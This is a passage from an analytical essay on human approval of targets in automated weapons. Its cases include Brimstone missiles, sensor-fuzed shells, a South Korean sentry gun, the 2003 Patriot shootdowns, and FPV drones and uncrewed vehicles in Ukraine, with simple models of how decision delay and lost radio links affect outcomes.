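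In the RAF's trials, which included moving targets and all the attack modes, 21 of 22 Brimstone missiles hit. That hit rate doesn't show what the missile would do with a friendly tank in the search area. SIPRI reports that Brimstone can reject buses, cars and buildings, whose radar signatures differ from a tank's, but it would presumably attack the friendly tank because a radar signature can't show which army a tank belongs to.

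### Did rules of engagement force Britain to add a laser?

According to the usual account, Britain added a laser seeker to the Brimstone missile so that a person could point out the target, because rules of engagement in Afghanistan had made its self-guiding mode unusable. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* gives this account and says the rules required someone to watch the attack until impact, because a school bus and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same on radar.

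Other sources support the outline of this account. CSIS, a Washington research institute, dates the RAF's urgent request for a laser seeker to 2007, and the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* dates the missile's first operational use to 2009. MBDA, the missile's maker, gives a similar reason for involving a person. Its datasheet *Brimstone* (2017) advertises an "Operator-In-The-Loop capability to meet restrictive rules of engagement". None of these sources quotes the rules, so "unusable" is still only Defense Media Network's description.

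Britain added the laser because its enemy had changed, as well as because of a legal restriction. The Taliban weren't fighting in tanks, so a missile built to search for armour and ignore cars would have found little to attack in Afghanistan even if the rules had been loose. Britain needed to hit pickups and small groups of people, which only someone watching their behaviour could tell from the civilians around them. The case therefore strongly supports human approval for strikes on pickups in a village, but supports it much less for strikes on a column of T-72s.

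Britain kept the radar in its Brimstone missile. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023) lists three modes: laser guidance, laser and radar together for fast targets in clutter, and fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. In the first two, a person has to mark the target, which limits how many vehicles an aircraft can attack at a time. If one operator had to hold a laser on each target for a full 35-second flight, twelve missiles would take seven minutes. In a radar salvo, all twelve could arrive within seconds of each other.

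The RAF first fired such a salvo in combat near Sebha, Libya, in 2011. It fired about two dozen missiles at a large concentration of government armoured vehicles, and observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. NATO had already located the concentration, so a person had chosen the group, though the missiles selected the individual vehicles. This is close to the Pentagon's idea of an operator selecting a "specific target group", and it is much safer than sending missiles to look for any tank in a district.

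### Brimstone in Ukraine

Britain confirmed in April 2022 that it would send Brimstone to Ukraine, where crews launched it from the ground, at first from adapted commercial trucks. Forces News' *British Brimstone missiles appear to destroy Russian tanks in Ukraine* describes footage of two vehicles, which the Ukrainians called tanks, apparently being destroyed far behind the front. UK Defence Journal's *British Brimstone missiles filmed destroying Russian tanks* reproduces a 17 May post that described the two strikes as very close together. Oryx (2023), an open-source tracker of military equipment, counted more than 600 missiles of the first type, as a lower limit.

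Which guidance mode the Ukrainians used matters for human control, but the public accounts don't establish it. Two quick hits could have come from a radar-guided salvo or from missiles guided by two lasers. The War Zone's *Truck-Mounted Brimstone Missile Launcher Emerges In Ukraine* puts the likely range from the ground at about five miles. A truck crew can't normally see a tank that far away, so laser guidance would need a soldier or a drone near the target to mark it, while the radar mode would need only a location.

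Overt Defense's *Brimstone 2 Missiles in Use in Ukraine* (2022) reports that the missiles filmed earlier in the war had cloudy nose domes, while a later one seemed to have a clear dome. In photographs from Libya, missiles with the laser seeker have clear domes. The first missiles used in Ukraine may therefore have had only radar. If so, nobody could have designated individual targets for them, and in the spring of 2022 Ukraine was firing missiles that selected which tanks to hit. This is a guess based on poor-quality video, and UK Defence Journal describes the missile as having both radar and laser seekers.

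### Shells that search the ground

Artillery has a simpler weapon of the same kind. A sensor-fuzed shell, such as the German SMArt 155 or the Franco-Swedish BONUS, carries two submunitions and releases them at a point the gun crew has set. Each one spins as it falls, scanning the ground with its sensors. If the sensors detect something with the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle, the submunition fires a metal slug through its roof, where the armour is thin. Otherwise, the submunition destroys itself.

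The gun crew chooses where to aim the shell and sets the fuze time, which determines when the shell opens. The submunition then selects the target and the moment to fire, using a definition of a vehicle that engineers settled years earlier. The flight from the gun to the ground takes perhaps a minute, and nobody can recall the shell during that time.

A minute is long enough for the wrong vehicle to enter the area a submunition searches. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in that time. If the submunition searches a circle 200 metres across, the tank an observer reported will be well outside it unless the gunners aimed ahead of the tank. If a different armoured vehicle has driven into the circle, the submunition will attack that one. This problem mostly disappears when the target is parked.

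It may be fairest to compare a sensor-fuzed shell with an ordinary shell, which explodes wherever it lands and can kill anyone within tens of metres. A sensor-fuzed shell that finds no vehicle is supposed to hit nobody. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions treats a weapon's ability to find its own target as protection for civilians. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if they meet several conditions, one of which is that each submunition can detect and engage a single target. However, the same sensor could be an improvement in a shell that replaces a barrage but a step backwards in an automatic tank gun, which would replace a gunner who can see the target.

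### A gun turret with a password

Unlike a missile or shell already in flight, a gun can hold its fire for a second check of the target. Buyers of the Super aEgis II, the closest existing thing to an automatic tank turret, have preferred that it do so. SIPRI describes it as a South Korean sentry gun with a heavy machine gun and cameras that can reportedly detect a person three kilometres away by day. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to carry out the whole process by itself, including a spoken warning to the person it had detected.

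Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then offered three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the first, an operator has to enter a password before the gun can fire. The company said all its users at the time had chosen that mode. An older South Korean sentry, the SGR-A1, could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender, but it also handed over to a person when it detected someone.

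These buyers could have had automatic fire and turned it down, which counts against the forecast that armies will adopt anything that lets them fire faster. But the guns protected air bases and other fixed sites, where an operator has plenty of time to decide about an intruder on foot, far from the fence, and did not face fire from a tank. Armies might not keep the password in a vehicle expected to meet a T-72 at 700 metres.

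### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence crews have supervised fast automatic weapons for decades, so their mistakes are the best available warning of what could go wrong when a tank commander supervises a weapon and can stop it from firing. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) covers 28 air defence systems and looks closely at several that had shot down the wrong aircraft, including the American Patriot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery also locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery.

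Two of Patriot's eleven engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the long-run rate could be much lower. A system with a long-run rate of 5%, which would still be terrible for tanks, would fire on friends at least twice in eleven engagements about 10% of the time.

The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria covered the many such missiles found worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could fit them. The battery's electronic friend-or-foe query got no reply. British investigators found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

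Bode and Watts conclude that supervisors like these often lack the time and the understanding to intervene. They want operators to know how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, to understand the situation, and to be able to question the system's choices. By their account, the Patriot crews had little of this. The Army knew that the classification and the friend-or-foe query were unreliable, but it kept promising a technical fix instead of clearly warning its operators. It also cut their training because it had become confident in the automatic mode.

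Bode and Watts say that the Army used Patriot in automatic mode, which leaves people only a veto, but they quote British investigators, who wrote that the Patriot crew "launched the missile". If so, the Tornado crew died after a human approved a wrong label for their aircraft. The case would then be evidence about human approval as well as supervision, and a formal requirement for the Patriot crew to approve each launch wouldn't have saved the Tornado crew. American law has required an "affirmative human decision" for this kind of weapon since the 1980s without defining the phrase. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, thought that in practice a "warm body" at the controls was enough to satisfy it.

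Nor does more time reliably prevent the error. Bode and Watts also examine three shootdowns of airliners. The table compares two of them with the Tornado and leaves out Malaysia Airlines flight 17, for which they give no decision time:

| Aircraft shot down | Time to decide | What misled the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, Iran, 2020 | About 10 seconds | Warnings of incoming cruise missiles, and no contact with superiors |
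| British Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | The computer's label, and no reply to the friend-or-foe query |
| Iran Air flight 655, 1988 | About 4 minutes | A belief that the airliner was descending, when the ship's system had it climbing |

In the last case, the screens on the American cruiser *Vincennes* showed more accurate information than the crew acted on. The captain of a nearby frigate, working from the same radar data, held his fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. Bode and Watts chose all these cases because they were disasters, so they can't show how often supervisors catch a mistake in time. But they show that the machine's label or the crew's own fear can determine the decision long before time runs out.

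### From the sky to the ground

Supervising an automatic weapon looks easier when the targets are tanks, because they move slowly. In the minute that the Patriot crew had, a jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 kilometres, while a tank driving across country covers a few hundred metres. An automatic turret in an ambush could mark a target and give the commander half a minute to watch it before the turret fired.

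In a meeting engagement, though, the commander's time depends on how soon the enemy gun will fire, and hardly at all on the target's speed. The commander would then have less time to press a stop button than the Patriot crew had, and perhaps less than the ten seconds in Iran.

A fixed test for identifying targets would also work less well on the ground than in the air. Most things in the sky are aircraft, missiles or birds, and the aircraft usually follow assigned routes at known heights. A turret's software would have to distinguish targets from hedges, wrecks, barns and lorries, and most vehicles would be partly hidden. Patriot's designers had an easier task, and a friendly jet could still meet the criteria they produced.

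Unlike the lieutenant in the Patriot battery, who was looking at symbols on a screen, a tank commander can look at the vehicle itself through a separate sight, and may recognise a Challenger that the software has misidentified as a T-72. This advantage shrinks if the commander supervises several uncrewed tanks remotely and sees only their camera feeds. It also depends on the commander paying attention. Bode and Watts report that poor vigilance contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, since people whose only job is to monitor a machine find it hard to stay alert. A commander who also has to direct the driver and talk on the radio is more likely to be overloaded than bored, but that makes it just as hard to catch a mistake in one second.

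After the shootdowns, new rules required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. Hawley thought this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a request to go up the chain and back. Restoring approval in a crewed tank would cause much less delay, because the person who has to give it is sitting in the turret.

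## Armoured fighting since 2022: drones, uncrewed vehicles and lost radio links

In Ukraine, the person who decides to attack a tank is often several kilometres away, watching a video feed from a drone. The argument that people decide too slowly is based on duels between tanks. If tanks seldom fight each other now, a delay of a second or two for a human decision matters less overall than the duel calculations suggest. But a gunner who operates a weapon by radio can't control it if the link is lost, however quickly they decide.

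### How often tanks meet

Early accounts of the war disagree about how common tank-on-tank combat was. European Security & Defence's *Lessons from Ukraine* (2023) called it relatively common, though often between just two tanks at very close range. Watling and Reynolds interviewed Ukrainian crews and commanders in the spring of 2023 for *Meatgrinder* (2024), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, and reported that such fights had become relatively rare by then. Those that still happened were usually at less than 1,000 metres, and sometimes at 50 metres in towns.

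Later accounts also suggest that tank duels are rare. European Security & Defence's *Armoured Fury* (2024) says that tanks seldom meet, and that when they do, the fights are brief and involve only a few vehicles. Kyiv Post calls tank shootouts "practically unheard of". In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian platoon commander, Valentyn Bohdanov, remembers tanks trading blows like boxers earlier in the war and says this is now all but impossible. His own T-72 sits under netting and is used as static artillery. These are impressions from soldiers and analysts, and nobody seems to have been counting duels.

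There are also fewer tanks near the front to encounter. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) gives Ukrainian surveillance figures of 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front line in the first 24 days of August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Some tanks will have escaped detection by hiding, as Bohdanov's does, and Russia soon brought more tanks back for deliberate attacks.

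*Meatgrinder* reports that when tanks did clash, the speed of the engagement decided the result. This finding directly supports the argument from speed, but that speed includes finding the enemy, turning the turret and loading, so it doesn't show that anyone lost because a commander stopped to think. The first hit didn't always decide the fight, either. Ukrainian crews said one shot could kill a Russian tank if it struck between the turret and the sloping front of the hull, but explosive armour stopped most anti-tank weapons, and some crews hit a tank several times with missiles fired from the gun without knocking it out. Breaking a track often worked, because the enemy crew usually abandoned a tank that couldn't move.

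At the other extreme, a Ukrainian Leopard 2A6 reportedly hit a Russian T-72 from 5.5 kilometres away. In *Ukraine’s Leopard 2A6 reportedly hit Russian T-72B3 at 5.5 km* (2026), Euromaidan Press describes the claim as unconfirmed and says such a hit would probably need a slow or stationary target, and perhaps a drone to spot it. The round would take more than three seconds to arrive. A crew shooting at that distance usually has time to check the target again before firing.

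Tanks now mostly do work other than fighting other tanks. Watling and Reynolds describe Russian tanks firing indirectly like artillery, hitting firing positions from two kilometres away, and racing forward, often at night, to shoot at Ukrainian troops as they rotate. The targets in these jobs are mainly people and the places they shelter in, so the legal case for a human decision is stronger than it is in a duel between tanks.

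### What destroys tanks

An unnamed NATO official told the magazine *Foreign Policy* that first-person-view (FPV) drones, small drones that a pilot steers into the target by video, accounted for about two-thirds of recent Russian tank losses. Online.UA's *NATO says Ukraine destroyed two-thirds of Russian tanks by FPV drones* repeats the claim and notes that Ukraine was badly short of artillery shells, so it was using drones where it might otherwise have used guns. By that figure, mines, artillery, missiles, aircraft and other tanks together caused the remaining third, so duels between tanks caused at most a third of the losses and probably far less.

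The larger percentages that people often quote are for casualties among soldiers, not tank losses. Reuters, citing the French Institute of International Relations, reports that drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025. *Historical Armor Losses* (Powers, 2025), an article for the US Army, puts the 2025 share at 60 to 80%.

Counts of Russian tank losses differ widely. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed 10,000 by 10 February 2025, when, according to Army Technology, the open-source tracker Oryx had counted 3,740. Of these, 2,672 were destroyed and the rest were damaged, abandoned or captured. Oryx's regularly updated list, *Attack on Europe* (2022), includes a vehicle only if there is a picture of it, so the total is a minimum. Powers, who gives Oryx's total on 1 June 2025 as 4,030, suggests that Ukraine's general staff includes damaged tanks that Russia recovers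 and repairs, and may count some of them twice.

Finding the cause of each loss is harder still, because several weapons often contribute to it. An anonymous military expert told IStories (2025), a Russian investigative outlet, that destroying a tank often takes a dozen small FPV drones. One can be enough to break a track, though, and then more drones or artillery destroy the tank. If a mine stops a tank, a drone sets it alight and a shell hits the wreck, three units may each claim to have destroyed it. Footage probably exaggerates the drones' share of losses, because drones record their hits and mines don't.

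Mines are hard to reconcile with the strict rule. Watling and Reynolds report that Russia uses rockets to scatter anti-tank mines with magnetic fuzes. Ukrainian forces lay mines across an expected route while the Russians are still assembling. A person chooses the place, but the mine goes off under whatever vehicle triggers it, which could be an ambulance or one of the army's own tanks. This is advance authorisation with a much cruder test than "resembles a T-72", and it does not expire unless the mine has a built-in time limit. Armies that use such mines have already accepted that some tanks will be destroyed without anyone approving them as targets.

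### A drone attack from launch to impact

In most FPV drone attacks, by contrast, a pilot flies the weapon to the target. The following attack is invented, but it fits the methods that Watling and IStories describe.

A reconnaissance drone finds a T-72 leaving a line of trees. An officer in a command post compares its position with those of Ukrainian vehicles, decides that the tank is Russian, and sends the position to an FPV drone pilot ten kilometres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, the FPV drone needs six minutes to reach the tank. The reconnaissance drone keeps the tank in view throughout, and the officer can call off the attack if the tank turns out to be Ukrainian.

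The decision on this target comes minutes before impact, so a few more seconds of checking would hardly matter. Artillery works on a similar timescale. Watling and Reynolds found that Russian guns took about three to five minutes to engage a target that a drone had found, so two seconds of checking would add about one per cent. They also describe a Russian system that lets an observer send a target straight to the guns, and say that the commander is then "on" the loop without needing to be in it. Only the commander has dropped out of the chain, and a person is still in the loop in the strict sense because the observer chose the target.

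Over the last kilometre, which takes 36 seconds, the pilot sees the tank through the FPV drone's camera and picks a spot to hit. At 300 metres, with about eleven seconds left to fly, the tank's jammer breaks up the picture and the pilot can no longer steer.

Terminal guidance is meant for this stretch. In the version that Ukrainian operators call "pixel lock", the pilot marks the tank on the screen while the picture is still good. Software then steers the drone to keep the marked patch in the middle of the camera's view, which it can do without a radio link and without recognising the target as a tank.

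This counts as a human decision on the target, because the drone could not attack that T-72 until a person had chosen it. The software only finishes the flight, much as gravity and the fins do for a shell. But the pilot can't reverse the decision, and eleven seconds is long enough for the tank's crew to start climbing out. The lock can also slip onto a bush, a wreck or another vehicle, and the drone then hits something nobody approved.

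Ukrainian pilots had a low opinion of pixel lock in August 2025. One commander told Watling that his pilots "would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed", because it was far less effective against most targets. The prevailing view was that it helped against air defence systems, antennas and other drones, which have fairly regular outlines, unlike a tank hung with screens and branches. The software may well have improved since, and an army that keeps a person in control because the person hits more often will lose that reason once the software is as accurate.

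Watling also noticed that drone operators could see far more targets than they could hit, so human approval was not what limited the rate of killing, at least in those units.

### Choosing before the link breaks

Whether a lost link leaves room for a human decision depends on which comes first, the pilot's identification of the tank or the loss of the picture. If the pilot can identify the tank from a distance *Rᵢ*, the link fails at a distance *Rⱼ*, and the drone flies at speed *v*, the time left for choosing is

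$$t = \frac{R_i - R_j}{v}$$

Suppose the pilot can identify a tank at 600 metres and flies at 100 kilometres an hour:

| Distance at which the link fails | Time to choose the target |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 18 s |
| 300 m | 11 s |
| 500 m | 3.6 s |
| 600 m or more | None |

A tank commander in a duel can always accept the risk of taking another second to decide, but the pilot in the last row cannot, because a stronger jammer leaves no time to decide.

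The army could then abandon the attack or let the drone look for a tank by itself, which would be advance authorisation of the kind a radar-guided Brimstone uses. It could also have a person approve the target using the reconnaissance drone, which may be outside the jammed area. That satisfies the strict rule if the FPV drone can find the same tank again, which is easy when one T-72 is alone in a field and much harder when there are four and one is Ukrainian.

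Armies also try to preserve the link between pilot and drone. Both sides' pilots can fly drones on fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect, although Watling warns that the enemy can still find and strike the pilot. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* traces a Russian escalation in January 2026 chiefly to the large-scale fitting of Starlink satellite terminals to drones, which extended the range of Russian FPVs. Jamming therefore creates demand for better links as well as for weapons that choose their own targets.

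### Guns on vehicles without a crew

Ukraine's ground drones carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, according to its defence minister in the Reuters report. They mostly bring up supplies and evacuate the wounded, but some carry weapons. The units Watling studied, among Ukraine's best, had concluded that guns on uncrewed ground vehicles were ideal for pinning down defenders during an assault, because a gun that keeps firing from outside a prepared position is likely to draw fire. Uncrewed vehicles more like tanks may follow. Russia has reportedly shown a working prototype of one, the Shturm, which is based on the T-90.

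The Ukrainian rule that Watling describes covers when the vehicles may open fire, not how an operator approves each target. The vehicles creep into positions to one side of the planned attack and should not fire until the assault troops are ready. Suppressive fire is often aimed at a trench or treeline where nobody is visible, so the operator is then approving a place to fire at rather than a specific person or vehicle.

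Watling saw uncrewed ground vehicles being driven remotely from the brigade's rear. He writes that a two-second video delay doesn't cause undue trouble for a vehicle moving at 12 to 15 kilometres an hour, but would probably make an FPV drone pilot crash. The two seconds is his example of a tolerable delay, not a measured average. In that time the ground vehicle travels about eight metres at most, while an FPV drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 56.

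Delay is a bigger problem for shooting than for driving. An enemy tank crossing the view at 20 kilometres an hour moves 11 metres in two seconds, more than the length of its hull, so an operator aiming by hand would aim at empty ground. The vehicle would need software to keep the gun on the target after the operator has marked it. The operator could still approve the shot, but the picture would be out of date and could show a soldier holding a rifle when he has just raised his hands.

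In an even duel at the middle kill rate used earlier, an uncrewed tank with two seconds of radio delay and half a second for approval would have a 39% chance of winning. A crew on board that took the same half-second would have a 48% chance. Most of the disadvantage comes from the radio delay, and the order to fire also has to travel back to the tank.

A broken link does more damage than a slow one. Suppose the link works in a share *q* of fights, and that in the others the vehicle holds its fire and loses. With an enemy kill rate of *b* per second, that reduces the vehicle's chances as much as a delay in every fight of

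$$d = \frac{-\ln q}{b}$$

At a kill rate of 0.1, a link that fails in one fight in twenty does as much harm as a half-second delay in every fight. The equivalent delay is 2.2 seconds if the link fails in one fight in five, and about seven seconds if it fails in half. Even a modest jammer could therefore cancel the gains from years of work to cut tenths of a second from the commander's approval time.

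An uncrewed vehicle may lose its radio link to jamming by its own side. Ukrainian planners want aggressive jamming before and during an assault to keep Russian drones away, and Watling notes that this interferes with their own drones' control frequencies. Units have to coordinate jamming and radio traffic, sometimes down to the platoon. Armed uncrewed ground vehicles have to open fire while this jamming is under way. If their link isn't dependable, a commander could approve a particular trench beforehand and let the gun fire at it for a fixed ten minutes. A person would still choose the place, much as in an artillery barrage. The gun would have to stop strictly on time, because the commander's own infantry would be about to enter the trench.

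### An empty vehicle can wait

An uncrewed vehicle has less need to shoot first, because an army can let it take a hit while someone checks who it is facing. It also has no crew to defend, so its operator has less reason than a soldier in a turret to treat an ambiguous movement of another tank's gun as an attack, though nearby troops may still need protecting.

By the earlier calculation, a two-second look in an even duel prevents as much harm as it causes when about 19% of the highlighted vehicles are friendly, if the commander catches half of the software's mistakes. If an army counts losing an uncrewed vehicle as a fifth as bad as destroying a friendly tank with its crew, the figure falls to just under 5%. That fraction is arbitrary, and a commander with two such vehicles and an infantry company behind them would probably set it higher, because the company depends on them for support.

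Crewed tanks can also sometimes absorb hits. The crews of one Ukrainian platoon of captured Russian tanks expected between two and twelve hits in each operation and had kept the vehicles running for more than a year. Suitably modified armour can survive 10 to 15 FPV drone hits with repairable damage. This makes it less urgent to destroy everything that might attack, but it helps little against another tank's gun at 700 metres.

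An uncrewed vehicle can wait for a person to decide at less risk than a crewed tank, but it is also more likely to lose contact with that person. If its owners are willing to lose it, they can set it to stop firing when the radio link fails. This is harder if their attack depends on it.

### Preparing for the rare duel

An army that expected only the kind of war now being fought in Ukraine could give the tank duel very little weight, but few armies can be sure of that. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Reuters that the tank's role is diminished for now, but that it is too soon to write tanks off because a new technology might allow armies to manoeuvre again. Watling says it isn't obvious that NATO forces preparing to fight Russia in 2028 should copy the methods of Ukrainian units holding a defensive line in 2025.

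Trench Art's *When a Ukrainian T-64 Blasts a Russian Vehicle at Point-Blank Range*, a blog post, suggests that close tank fights became more common again as Ukrainian jamming grounded Russian drones. Its example is weak evidence for tank duels, since the T-64 was shooting at a wheeled troop carrier whose crew may already have left, but the mechanism is plausible. Ukrainian assaults usually begin at dusk or dawn, when vehicles are close to the temperature of their surroundings, and in bad weather if possible, because both hinder drones. The same conditions make it difficult to see through a thermal sight. Tanks are therefore most likely to meet at short range when it is hardest for crews or software to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones.

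That prospect is the best support from this war for the argument from speed. The way Ukraine has fought so far supports it less, because Ukrainian drone pilots have kept choosing targets themselves even though their army had every incentive to abandon any practice that reduced its kills.

Those who want a person to approve each target can also argue that jamming can't stop a commander inside the tank from doing so. This is a reason to keep crews in vehicles that have to fight at close range, although it puts people in the most dangerous place on the battlefield to preserve a rule. The case for advance authorisation is stronger for a jammed uncrewed vehicle than for a crewed tank facing a fast opponent, because the crew can still look and decide, however hurriedly, while the uncrewed vehicle can fire only under permission given before the link was lost.
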